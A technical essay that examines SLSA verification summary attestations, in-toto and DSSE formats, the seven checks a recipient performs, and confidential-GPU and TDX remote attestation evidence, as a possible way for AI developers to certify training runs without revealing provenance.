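# SLSA verification summary attestations as a substitute for confidential-GPU training evidence

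## Provenance, signed statements and remote attestation

A verification summary attestation (VSA) is a short signed file in which a verifier states whether a piece of data passed a named policy. The format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering between source code and user. The recipient of a VSA can act on it without seeing the records the verifier examined. AI developers might find such a format useful because some recent data-centre processors can sign reports about their own state, and a developer that trains a model on them may have good reasons not to share those reports.

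A hospital buying a model from the company that trained it may want to know that the weights it receives (the numbers that make up the trained model) came out of the training run the company describes, with the datasets it lists. A regulator might want to know the same. The company has relevant records: the version of the training code, the list of datasets, the settings and the machine logs. Records of where, when and how someone produced a piece of data are called its provenance, and in this case they contain much of what a competitor would most like to learn.

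SLSA's maintainers suggest the VSA as a sanitised summary for closed-source software producers who want to keep details of the provenance private. A producer might have a legal reason, such as a duty not to name a supplier, or a security reason, such as an unannounced fix for a vulnerability that attackers could still exploit. The maintainers had ordinary software in mind, but the legal reason extends fairly easily to training, since a developer who licenses a dataset under a confidentiality clause may be unable to name its supplier.

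### Digests, signatures and the layers of an attestation

These methods rely mainly on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and with a sound function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. A 256-bit digest can therefore identify a set of weights that fills hundreds of gigabytes. With the older MD5 function, attackers can construct two files that share a digest, so a malicious file can pass for a harmless one. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact data. This check does not show whether the signed content is true.

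The simplest way to use these tools is to sign the file itself. SLSA's maintainers point out that such a signature carries only one bit of information, and the signer and verifier must agree separately on what it means. A developer's signature on its weights could mean that it made them, tested them, or cleared them for sale, and each additional meaning requires another set of keys. A software attestation solves this by stating the meaning in the signed content, so the signature shows only who made the statement and one key can sign many kinds of statements.

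Software attestations in the form that SLSA recommends have three layers. The outermost is an envelope in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). Sigstore's *package dsse*, part of an open-source toolset for signing software, defines its fields: the payload, a label for the payload's type, and a signature over both. With *t* for the type and *p* for the payload, the signer signs the string

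`DSSEv1 len(t) t len(p) p`

with a space between the parts. The lengths fix the border between type and payload. Without them an attacker might shift that border and get a recipient to read the same signed bytes as a different kind of document.

The envelope contains a statement in a format from in-toto, a supply-chain security project under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The statement ties the claim to particular artifacts, which are fixed pieces of data identified by digests. Its "subject" field lists the artifacts, each with one or more digests and an optional name. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a recipient matches subjects purely by digest, regardless of content type. Two sets of digests match if any one digest agrees, so both sides must agree beforehand on which hash functions to accept. A recipient that accepts both MD5 and SHA-256 gets only the security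 of MD5. Large models usually come as many files, so the statement can list each file as a subject, or the developer can pack the whole directory into one artifact.

The innermost layer, the predicate, holds the claim, and a field in the statement names the predicate's type. Two such types are provenance, which has fields for a build's platform, parameters and inputs, and the VSA, which has fields for the verifier, the policy and the verdict. Because the outer layers stay the same, software that can store and look up one type of attestation can do so for all of them.

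### SLSA's tracks and levels

SLSA divides supply-chain security into tracks, each covering one part of the chain, and divides each track into increasingly strict levels. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, has two tracks. The Build track covers the step from inputs to finished product. The Source track, new in this version, covers how people write, review and store source code. Its requirements range from plain version control at level 1 to mandatory review by two trusted people at level 4. In the release announcement, SLSA's maintainers described version 1.2 as compatible with version 1.1 and said two more tracks were in development, one for build environments and one for dependencies.

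A "build", in SLSA's vocabulary, is any process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts. Usually that means compiling a program. A training run fits the definition too, with code, data and perhaps an older model going in and new weights coming out, and SLSA's maintainers allow for artifacts other than software. The requirements of the Build track are these:

- **Level 1** requires provenance that identifies the output by its digest and describes how the producer made it. The provenance may be incomplete and unsigned. It catches honest mistakes, and anyone can forge it.
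- **Level 2** requires a hosted build platform, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build, that generates and signs the provenance itself. Changing the product or the record afterwards now breaks the match or the signature. Forgery takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one.
- **Level 3** requires a hardened platform. One build must not be able to influence another, and the signing key must stay out of reach of the steps that the user defines. To forge provenance an attacker needs to exploit a vulnerability, which SLSA's maintainers consider beyond most adversaries.

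Level 0 stands for no requirements at all.

SLSA has two important limits for trained models. First, even at level 3, the list of dependencies, meaning everything the build fetches, is complete only on a "best effort" basis. The platform must record every parameter the user passes in, so a dataset that the developer names as a parameter will show up, but one that the training script downloads by itself may not. Second, SLSA defends against tampering by outsiders and individual insiders, but its maintainers say it has no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software. At levels 2 and 3, the platform signs the provenance, and the platform includes the people and organisations that run it. An AI developer that trains in its own data centre is both producer and platform, so its signed provenance is essentially its own word.

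The draft of SLSA's *Build Environment track* addresses part of this gap. The Build track simply trusts the machine that runs the build, whereas the draft would add requirements for that machine. Level 1 would require signed provenance for the disk or container image from which the environment starts. Level 2 would add a check by the host's software that the environment booted correctly. Level 3 would back the check with hardware, so that it would not rely on host software that may be compromised. Level 3 covers the state in which the build starts. The draft mentions checks during the build only as a possible level 4, and it excludes physical attacks on the hardware. It also warns that the whole document may be changed or discarded. The draft would connect SLSA to remote attestation, an older technique whose name is easily confused with SLSA's own attestations.

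### Remote attestation and confidential GPUs

SLSA's maintainers say a software attestation is "not to be confused with a remote attestation in the trusted computing world". Both are signed, but they have little else in common. A software attestation is a statement about an artifact. Anyone with a key can make one, and it applies to the artifact for as long as the digest matches. Remote attestation is a procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party what hardware it has and what software it is running. The proof covers only the machine's state at that moment, so a machine that passes may be running something else an hour later.

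Typically, the machine takes measurements, which are digests of its firmware, software and configuration, and a key held in the hardware signs them. The signed bundle is called a quote. It often includes a nonce, a random number just chosen by the party requesting the quote, so that nobody can pass off an old quote as new. Evidence about a training run needs a quote, provenance and a link between them, because a quote need not mention the weights, and provenance describes the weights but requires trust in the machine.

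The relevant machines have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or alter. *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group at the Linux Foundation, lists three properties of a TEE: data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. According to the consortium, the data's owner must trust at least the hardware manufacturer and whoever is responsible for the code inside the TEE.

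Confidential GPUs extend a TEE to the memory of the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training, and they can sign reports about their own state. NVIDIA introduced the feature with its Hopper generation (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025) and now also lists it for Blackwell and Rubin (*Confidential AI Solutions*). The GPU depends on a suitable host, for which Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, specify an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, features that isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the computer.

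### Who vouches for what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, sets out the common vocabulary engineers use to describe remote attestation. The document is informational and prescribes no data format. The five most important roles it defines map onto a training run roughly as follows.

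| Role | Task | In a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server, with its CPU and GPUs |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The chip makers |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good measurements for comparison | The chip makers for firmware; the developer or an auditor for the training software |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and signs an attestation result | An audit firm, a cloud company, a chip maker or a public body |
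| Relying party | Acts on the attestation result | The customer or the regulator |

The architecture allows one organisation to fill several roles. For example, a chip maker that runs an appraisal service for its own products is the endorser, reference value provider and verifier. If the developer supplies the reference values for its own training software, a match shows that the server loaded the software the developer named, but not whether that software does what the developer promised.

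Appraisal happens twice. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy and with the reference values. The relying party then compares the verifier's result with its own policy, which might limit the age of the result or the verifiers it accepts. The relying party expresses its trust in a verifier by storing that verifier's public key, or the key of an authority that certifies the verifier, as a "trust anchor". Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice that one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system, so storing a verifier's key does not make the verifier more trustworthy.

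### Two routes for the evidence

Birkholz and colleagues describe two basic ways to pass evidence and results between parties. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back an attestation result, which it can keep and show to several relying parties. They compare this to a citizen who shows a birth certificate at the passport office and afterwards shows only the passport at the border. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers.

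The difference matters a great deal to a developer with secrets. In a background check, the relying party doesn't need to read the evidence, but the evidence passes through it, and Birkholz and colleagues note that this may reveal sensitive contents to it. In the passport model, the evidence can stop at the verifier, but the relying party sees only a result that the developer obtained earlier, and can only decide whether to accept the verifier that issued it.

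A VSA that a developer shares with its customers roughly follows the passport model. The developer submits provenance and hardware evidence, the verifier checks them against a policy and signs the summary, and the developer can then pass the summary along with the weights to any number of customers. The subject of a VSA is an artifact, here the weights, whereas an attestation result in the RATS sense is about an attester, here a server. The developer also presents the summary on the server's behalf, because the server may be training another model or have been scrapped by the time a customer asks.

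The passport model also gives some reason to prefer a widely known format for results. Every relying party has to read the result, but only the verifier reads the evidence, so chip makers can choose whatever form they like for it. Birkholz and colleagues conclude that standardisation matters more for results than for evidence in this model. The VSA is already a published format with a fixed procedure for checking it.

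The routes can also be combined. Birkholz and colleagues describe how one relying party can run a background check and then give the result to the attester to use with other relying parties. A regulator with the legal power to see everything could be that first relying party. It would receive the full evidence, have a verifier appraise it, and let the developer show the resulting VSA to customers who have no such power.

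## What a verification summary attestation contains and how it is checked

A VSA is an in-toto statement with a specific predicate type. SLSA version 1.2 defines nine top-level fields for that predicate, five of them required. The example below uses all nine. Larkbase, a closed-source database, and Northgate, an audit firm, are fictional, and the digests are shortened to four characters.

```json
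{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "larkbase-4.2.0.tar.gz",
    "digest": {"sha256": "7be1..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/verification_summary/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": {
      "id": "https://northgate.example/release-checks",
      "version": {"policy-engine": "v3.1.4"}
    },
    "timeVerified": "2026-10-14T09:30:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "https://larkbase.example/larkbase-4.2.0.tar.gz",
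    "policy": {
      "uri": "https://northgate.example/commercial-release",
      "digest": {"sha256": "c04d..."}
    },
    "inputAttestations": [{
      "uri": "https://northgate.example/evidence/88213",
      "digest": {"sha256": "51fa..."}
    }],
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3"],
    "dependencyLevels": {
      "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3": 6,
      "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_1": 11,
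      "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_0": 2
    },
    "slsaVersion": "1.2"
  }
}
```

On 14 October 2026, Northgate checked the archive against its policy for commercial releases, and the archive passed at Build level 3. Northgate relied on one other attestation and rated 19 dependencies, two of which met no SLSA level. All of this is wrapped in a DSSE envelope, which holds Northgate's signature.

### What each field asserts

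The `subject` is part of the in-toto statement, not the predicate. It identifies the archive by its digest. Without the digest, the recipient could not reliably tell which file the signed verdict is about.

The mandatory `verifier.id` is a URI (an identifier that often looks like a web address) for the party that did the examination. It has to reflect "the trust base that consumers care about", and SLSA's maintainers leave the amount of detail to the issuer. Northgate could use one identifier for the whole firm, or separate ones for its automatic checks and its human auditors if customers would trust these differently. The field is needed because the signature shows only which key signed, and one key can serve several verifiers. Recipients must therefore accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. In SLSA's example, Google may sign for a verifier called Google Cloud Deploy, but GitHub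 may not. The optional `verifier.version` lists the versions of the verifier's tools. If one of those tools turns out to have a bug, this field helps people find the affected summaries without having to ask the verifier.

The optional `timeVerified` field records when the verification took place, which may be long after the build. A recipient can't apply a maximum age to a summary that lacks this field.

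The mandatory `resourceUri` field identifies what the artifact is supposed to be. A digest identifies a file's bytes but not their role, and the same bytes might be the current release of one product or an abandoned test version of another. The issuer should enter the address from which the producer expects recipients to download the file, so recipients know the right value without asking. If the issuer enters anything else, the producer must tell recipients what value to expect through another channel.

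The mandatory `policy` field must contain a URI for the policy and should contain a digest of its exact version. Without the digest, Northgate could later rewrite the policy under the same URI, and old summaries would appear to certify compliance with the new text. The URI only has to identify the policy and need not lead to a document the recipient can open.

The optional `inputAttestations` field lists the attestations on which the verifier based its decision. If the field is absent, the verifier may still have examined many attestations, since some verifiers don't support the field. If the list has any entries, it must be complete, and each entry must have a digest and should have a URI for fetching the attestation. An issuer that wants to disclose the provenance but conceal a second attestation it relied on must therefore list both or neither.

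Two mandatory fields record the verdict. `verificationResult` is PASSED or FAILED, depending on whether the artifact met the named policy. `verifiedLevels` lists the highest SLSA level the verifier confirmed on each track, or FAILED. An artifact that reaches only Build level 1 may still pass a lax policy. Each level implies the ones below it, so the list may have only one entry per track. `verifiedLevels` covers the artifact but not its dependencies.

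The optional `dependencyLevels` field counts the artifact's dependencies at each SLSA level, including the dependencies of dependencies. To fill it in, the verifier either checks the provenance of each dependency or finds an existing VSA for the dependency and uses the levels recorded there. The verifier counts each dependency once per track, at its highest level. If the field is missing, the verifier makes no claim about dependencies, but if it is present and empty, the verifier claims that the artifact has none. Software that writes an empty object by default would therefore make that claim by accident. For a trained model, it would almost always be false, since datasets and base models count as dependencies. Even a correctly filled field omits any dependencies that the provenance doesn't list.

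Finally, the optional `slsaVersion` names the version of SLSA that the verifier applied. Without it, the recipient should assume some unspecified version 1.x.

### Custom levels and unrecognised fields

`verifiedLevels` can also hold values that are not SLSA levels, as long as they don't begin with "SLSA_". Northgate might add NORTHGATE_LICENCES_CLEARED. Such a value means only what the issuer and the recipient have agreed, and two verifiers could use the same words for different things. To limit confusion, the Source track requires that any properties a project adds to the summaries for its source code start with ORG_SOURCE_, and the source-control system must enforce the prefix. The project still decides what those properties mean. A working draft of SLSA's next version adds "Verified Properties", a common way to express controls that fit none of the levels, or that software has in place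 without meeting the rest of a level.

A verifier that doesn't want to make a claim about a track can write SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED, or the equivalent for another track. This differs from level 0, which means the artifact meets no requirements. The unevaluated value is a valid entry for a mandatory field when the verifier's policy is unrelated to SLSA levels, as a policy about training hardware would be.

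Issuers can also add information in extension fields, which have URIs as names. Recipients must ignore any field they don't recognise. This lets old software read newer summaries, but it also means that an issuer can't use an extension field to restrict a verdict. If Northgate adds a field meaning "not for use in hospitals", a hospital whose software doesn't recognise the field will ignore it and accept the database. SLSA's maintainers call the principle "monotonic" and state it explicitly for provenance, where ignoring an extension should never turn a refusal into an acceptance. Extension fields are therefore suitable for supplementary detail, such as a GPU's firmware version, but anything that should stop a recipient from accepting must go in a field that recipients check.

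### How the format changed

The format began as version 0.1, and version 0.2 added fields for the resource and the input attestations. Version 1.0 changed the field names to their present style, added `slsaVersion` and allowed custom levels. The SLSA 1.0 text still required the timestamp and had neither the UNEVALUATED value nor a procedure for checking a summary. SLSA 1.1 added that procedure, the verifier's tool versions and a recommendation to include a digest of the policy, and it made the timestamp optional. Version 1.2 mainly adapted the level values to the new tracks.

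All 1.x versions share one type identifier, the `predicateType` in the example, because the maintainers change it only when a new version would break old software. The timestamp is arguably an exception, since a program written for version 1.0 that requires every mandatory field would reject a valid summary that has no timestamp.

### The seven checks

Suppose an attacker has taken over the site where Larkbase's customers download the database. The attacker can replace both the archive and its VSA but doesn't have Northgate's private key. SLSA's maintainers require every recipient to perform seven checks, each of which stops a different attack.

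1. **The signature is valid under a key the recipient already trusts.** The attacker could take the genuine VSA and change the digest in it to that of a malicious archive, which would invalidate Northgate's signature. The attacker could also sign a new VSA with another key, but the customer has no reason to trust that key.
2. **The subject matches the digest of the file received.** This catches an attacker who leaves the VSA alone and alters the archive.
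3. **The predicate type is that of a VSA.** Northgate may use the same key for other documents, such as test reports. Without this check, careless software could read one of those as a verdict.
4. **The named verifier belongs to the key that signed.** A customer might trust Larkbase's own key for provenance, for example. If someone uses that key to sign a summary and enters Northgate as the verifier, the signature is valid but the pair is wrong.
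5. **The resource is the expected one.** The attacker submits a different program to Northgate under its own name and receives a genuine VSA for it. The attacker then puts that program and its VSA in the place of Larkbase's. The signature, digest and verdict are all in order, and only `resourceUri` gives the swap away.
6. **The result is PASSED.** Northgate's signature on a failed verdict is just as valid as on a passed one, so software that stops after checking the signature would accept both.
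7. **The list of levels contains the expected value.** This stops a genuine pass at level 1 from satisfying a customer who requires level 3.

The maintainers allow recipients to check further fields as an optional eighth step. This step seems more important than its optional status suggests, because the seven mandatory checks do not cover the policy or the time. A customer who performs only those seven will accept a pass of any age, under any policy that Northgate applies, however lax. This may be tolerable for ordinary software, since the SLSA level has a public definition and conveys much of the attestation's meaning. A claim about a training run has no such level, so almost all of its meaning would be in the policy. A hospital that buys a model should therefore store the URI and digest of the policy it has agreed to, and compare both with those in the attestation.

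A maximum age is easy to add. A 2025 guest post on SLSA's blog demonstrates a checking program that rejects summaries older than a configured limit, with 24 hours as the example. The program also rejects a file whose digest matches but whose name doesn't, which is stricter than in-toto's rule of matching by digest alone. However, the post's sample VSA lacks the mandatory `resourceUri` field, and the program doesn't check for it, so the swap described under the fifth check could succeed if the attacker's file had the same name as the original. Even a recipient who performs all the checks relies on an honest verifier, and SLSA's maintainers warn that a VSA gives no protection against a compromised one.

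### Two ways to rely on a summary

SLSA's maintainers give two examples of how a recipient might use these checks. In the first, the customer leaves the whole decision to the verifier. In Larkbase's case, the customer checks that Northgate signed the summary, that it is about this archive at this address, that it is a VSA from Northgate's verifier, that the result is PASSED, and that the list of levels contains SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED. That last value is arbitrary, but the producer and the customer have to agree on it in advance. The maintainers compare this to traditional code signing, where a signature conveys only approval. A VSA used this way is still somewhat more informative because the signed text names the policy and the resource, so both sides can establish which policy the result referred to if a dispute arises later.

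In the second example, the customer requires Build level 2 or higher. The checks are the same except for the last one, where the customer accepts either SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2 or SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3. A summary lists only the highest level, so a program that looked only for level 2 would reject level 3 artifacts. According to the maintainers, checking the VSA in this case protects against the same threats as checking the provenance.

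The second arrangement makes the verifier more accountable to the customer. Build level 2 has a published definition, so an outsider who later obtains the provenance can check whether Northgate was right to award it. Under full delegation, the only standard is the verifier's own policy. SLSA version 1.2 has no level for hardware evidence, so a VSA about a confidential training run would have to follow the first example or use a custom value. A custom value provides little more accountability than full delegation unless the parties publish a precise definition of it.

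In both examples, the recipient checks a field called `slsaResult`, which does not exist. The change history for version 1.2 lists this typo for `verificationResult` as fixed, but the examples still contain it.

### What the format is for

Besides reporting a level, one stated purpose of the format is to let recipients delegate complicated policy decisions to a party they trust. A package registry, from which programmers download software libraries, can examine the provenance once when a producer uploads a package and then issue a VSA. Everyone who downloads the package then only has to check the VSA. A build platform could similarly check the disk image it is about to start against an existing VSA.

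The other purpose is confidentiality. SLSA's maintainers direct their advice on this to closed-source producers who sell to particular outside customers and want to build trust in their organisation or comply with audits and legal requirements. An AI company that licenses weights to hospitals and answers to a regulator fits this description well.

The advice doesn't cover who the verifier should be. The format allows Larkbase to examine its own provenance, name itself as the verifier and sign the result. For vendor software in general, the maintainers suggest that customers could prefer vendors who support their SLSA claims with credible evidence, or demand certification by a trusted third-party auditor. SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* describes the VSA more narrowly, as a statement from a neutral third party. SignPath has an interest in this narrower reading because it sells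 that service, but the narrower reading is also more useful to a buyer.

SignPath also points out that attestations of any kind achieve nothing if nobody checks them. Its example is a malicious release of axios, a JavaScript library distributed through the npm registry. npm supports SLSA attestations, and the genuine axios releases came with them. Users could have noticed that something was wrong with the malicious release, but they had no routine, automatic check in place.

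### Who issues VSAs now

Several companies document products that create VSAs for ordinary software. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* covers Macaron, a tool that tests software components against a policy. SignPath's *SLSA attestations* covers a commercial signing service, and Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* covers Provenance Governor, which checks packages against a company's own rules. SLSA's Source track also requires source-control systems, which store and track changes to source code, to issue VSAs. The three products and source-control systems differ considerably in how they fill in the same fields.

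| Issuer | `verifier.id` | `resourceUri` | `verifiedLevels` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's Macaron | The tool | Package identifier of the component | Present but empty |
| SignPath | The company | Identity of the publisher's certificate | A Build level |
| Gradle's Provenance Governor | An address specific to one package and one scan | Package identifier, including a digest | Absent |
| Source-control systems, under SLSA's rules | The verifier of the source code | Address of the code repository | A Source level, plus any properties of the project's own |

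**Macaron** departs furthest from the specification. In Oracle's documented schema, the subject has a URI, and Macaron adds a digest only if the component is also an artifact. Oracle's example covers a code repository at a particular commit (a saved state of the code), and the URI includes the commit's identifier. A person could compare the identifier by hand, but software that follows the second check would find no digest to match. The seventh check can't succeed either, because the list of levels is always empty in the current version. It is empty in Oracle's example even though the repository passed the policy's check for level 3 provenance. The level appears only in the policy text included in the summary, where standard software won't look for it.

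Macaron includes the full policy text but gives no URI for it, although the URI is the only thing the specification requires in the `policy` field. This is arguably an improvement for human readers, who can see exactly what Macaron tested, but it would be less welcome to a company whose policy is confidential. The verifier's identifier is also a weak point because it names only the tool, which many people can run, so the recipient has to work out from the signing key whose judgement it is relying on. Oracle presents the summaries both as a way to share results with others and as a cache that avoids repeating a resource-intensive verification. Most of these departures from the specification hardly matter for a cache inside one organisation.

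**SignPath** stays much closer to the specification, and recipients can check its summaries with slsa-verifier, the standard open-source program. They supply the file's digest, the verifier's identifier and public key, the expected resource and the required level, and the program checks the summary against these. SignPath fills `resourceUri` with details of the certificate that identifies the software's publisher, including its fingerprint and whether a recognised authority issued it. The specification allows this as long as recipients learn what value to expect. But if a publisher uses one certificate for all its products, they all have the same `resourceUri`, and the fifth check no longer stops an attacker from swapping one product for another.

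SignPath's *SLSA Attestations* explains that recipients must trust both SignPath's evaluation and the hosted build service, such as GitHub Actions, on which the producer created the software. SignPath studies the documentation of these services and runs its own tests, but it can't guarantee that their operators run them safely. Recipients don't have to trust the publisher for the properties in the summary, because SignPath takes its information from the build service's control layer rather than the publisher's settings. For the same reason, SignPath will not attest builds from systems that the customer operates, although customers can use its features to attest such builds themselves. That exclusion would cover an AI developer that trains in its own data centre. Hardware evidence is attractive partly because it might give an outside verifier something to examine in this case.

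Provenance Governor fills in the fields that Macaron leaves out. Gradle's example has a policy with a URI and a digest, and a list of input attestations, each with its own digest. But Gradle's list of fields doesn't include `verifiedLevels`, which is mandatory, so the seventh check fails here as well. The verifier's identifier contains the package name, package version and scan name, so a recipient can't store one fixed pair of key and verifier and has to accept a pattern of identifiers instead. The URIs for the policy and the input attestations are relative, so they are useful only to someone who knows which server they belong to. The example is clearly an illustration and not a summary that anyone issued, since one of its digests is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file.

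ActiveState, which builds programming-language runtimes for its customers, offers VSAs through a query interface. According to ActiveState's *Attestations*, they are available for finished artifacts but not for the source code the company copies from public repositories. The sample query requests format version 0.2, which predates the change of field names, so software for version 1.x would not accept the result. ActiveState is willing to attest to the code that builds its runtimes but not to share it, because the code is proprietary, which is close to an AI developer's reason for withholding information.

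Source-control systems are the only issuers for which the VSA is compulsory. Under the Source track, a system must issue a summary for every version of the code at level 1 or above, and a version without one counts as level 0. Anyone with access to the code must also have access to the summary. Recipients perform the usual checks, and SLSA's *Source* recommends that they also check the branch, the line of development the code comes from, so that nobody can pass off an experimental version as a release. Recipients can also set a maximum level to which they trust each system.

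SLSA's maintainers made the summary compulsory in the Source track because the underlying evidence has no common format. Source-control systems work in very different ways, so each may record provenance in its own way, and the VSA makes the results comparable. Hardware evidence from different chip makers presents a similar problem, so the Source track is perhaps the best precedent for a summary of a training run. The precedent is still young, however, and the sample source VSA in the guest post on SLSA's blog is synthetic. The post's author only supposes that GitHub might issue such a VSA.

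Pigweed, a Google project for embedded software, offers better evidence that someone relies on VSAs in practice. Its code includes a tool for a package registry that hard-codes the identifier of one internal Google verifier, the verifier's public key, and the level it must confirm, Build level 2. The key and identifier form the pairing of signer and verifier that the specification calls for.

### No VSA for a trained model

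No public VSA for a trained model appears to exist as of December 2026. The issuers above all deal with conventional software, and none documents a policy about training.

The closest thing to a VSA in use for models is a signature in the OpenSSF Model Signing format. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also hosts SLSA. According to OpenSSF, one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration files, tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model) and datasets together. A recipient can confirm that nobody has changed these files since they were signed. Unlike a VSA, the signature doesn't state whether the files passed a named policy.

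*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a short position paper, comes closer. It proposes signed in-toto statements about how a developer trained a model, tied to the digest of the finished weights. The statements would cover the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of accelerator and its driver versions, and the start and end of the run, with some items included only as hashes. A "promotion gate" would check the statements before an organisation admits the model to its systems. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

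Like a verifier, the gate compares attestations with a policy and reaches a decision, but it records the decision in an internal audit record rather than a summary for outsiders. Turning that record into a VSA would be fairly simple except that the possible outcomes differ. Tan and colleagues' gate can allow a model, block it, or quarantine it when the evidence is insufficient, while a VSA has only PASSED and FAILED. The verifier would therefore have to report insufficient evidence as a failure, express it through a custom level, or issue no summary.

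## What evidence a training run on confidential GPUs produces

Suppose a developer, D, trains a model on 128 machines, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel processors that support TDX. Each time D collects evidence from the whole cluster, it gets 128 CPU quotes, one per virtual machine, and 1,024 GPU reports. It needs both because a GPU alone is not a complete TEE. Intel (2026) explains that the confidential virtual machine on the CPU provides the measurements that establish trust in the GPU and manages the encrypted channel between them. D must also keep records that tie this evidence to the finished weights, and the verifier needs reference values and revocation data from the chip makers.

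### The CPU quote

A TDX quote describes one virtual machine and the processor under it. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, an IETF draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, describe the fields a verifier can extract. These matter most for D:

- `MRTD` is a 48-byte measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents.
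- `RTMR0` to `RTMR3` are four registers for measurements of whatever the machine loads after that.
- The security version numbers show how up to date Intel's own isolation software and firmware are.
- The debug attribute shows whether the host can read the virtual machine's private memory. A verifier should insist that debug mode is off.
- The report data is a space of 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine can fill as it likes, for example with a nonce, a public key or the digest of a longer record.
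- The platform instance ID identifies the physical machine.

Software can't overwrite a register, only extend it. With *H* for the hash function, each extension computes

`new value = H(old value, new measurement)`

so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Malicious code that loads late can't erase the measurement of itself. However, the registers contain only what the software in the virtual machine chose to measure. In Intel's sample token, `RTMR3` appears to be all zeros, so apparently nothing had extended it. If D's machines boot a standard image and download the training program afterwards, something in the image has to measure that program into a register. Otherwise the quotes look the same whatever program D runs.

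### The GPU report

NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory and never exposes it to software or the host, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The GPU's driver requests a report with a nonce, and the GPU returns signed measurements. NVIDIA says these cover the hardware configuration, the firmware (VBIOS), the state after start-up and during operation, the driver's microcode, and some proprietary data structures.

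The list doesn't include the program that D runs on the GPU. The training code appears only in the CPU's measurements, if at all, so 1,024 flawless GPU reports would look the same whether D trained on medical textbooks or pirated novels.

Each report comes with a certificate chain that leads from the individual GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier checks both and issues its findings as a set of claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, now at version 3.0, defines 31 claims for each GPU. Some cover whether the signature is valid, whether the nonce matches, whether any certificate has expired or been revoked, whether the verifier found the right reference values, and whether the measurements match them. Others give the GPU's model, driver and firmware versions, unique device identifier, and secure boot and debugging states. A verifier can't always take the definitions literally, because NVIDIA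 still defines one claim as true only for the Ampere and Hopper generations, while Intel's sample token has it as true for Blackwell GPUs.

NVIDIA packages the claims as a bundle of signed tokens, one for the overall result and one for each device. If any GPU fails, so does the overall result. These tokens are meant for immediate decisions, such as whether to send a machine a decryption key. Intel's sample token expires after five minutes, and the one in Kostal and colleagues' draft expires after eight hours. A training run can take months, so D has to archive the evidence itself or have a verifier record its result in a longer-lasting form, such as a VSA.

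### Reference values and revocation data

NVIDIA publishes its reference values as signed files, one for each version of the driver and the firmware. Anyone can list the available versions through a public service, as the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows. The verifier downloads the files for the versions that the GPU reports and compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values.

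It also sends a nonce to NVIDIA's revocation service and checks whether the certificates are still valid. NVIDIA marks the certificates of the reference files for pre-release drivers as "on hold". According to NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025), its attestation service accepted such drivers until December 2024 and now accepts them only if the client requests it, so the same GPU can pass or fail depending on that setting.

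For the CPU, the verifier checks the processor's security version against Intel's data to see whether it is current and which security advisories apply. In Intel's sample token, the processor is out of date and six advisories apply. The sample in Kostal and colleagues' draft also has an out-of-date processor, but its overall status is still "affirming". Both samples are illustrative, but they show that a verifier can return a positive result despite known, unpatched flaws if the policy allows it.

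D or an auditor has to supply the reference value for D's own training image, which is the disk or container image with the operating system, driver and training code. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* tells operators to register the image's SHA-256 digest as a reference value before releasing any production keys to the image.

### NVIDIA's remote service or local appraisal

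D or its verifier can have the GPU reports appraised in three ways. NVIDIA can compare them with reference values through its Remote Attestation Service and sign the result. The local verifier runs the comparison on the user's own machine. Trust Outpost is an on-site installation that requires an agreement with NVIDIA and, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, keeps local copies of the reference values and revocation data.

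NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the security of the remote service as "highest" and of the other two as "high", but gives no test or measurement to support this. It also recommends the local verifier for isolated networks and says it needs no network after the initial setup. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, where the local verifier relies on NVIDIA's online services for reference values and revocation. Trust Outpost seems to be the only suitable choice for a cluster with no internet connection.

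Intel's attestation service can appraise the TDX quote and the GPU reports together. It checks the quote itself and normally forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA, so it issues no token if NVIDIA's service is down. A request can cover at most eight GPUs, so D needs 128 requests per round.

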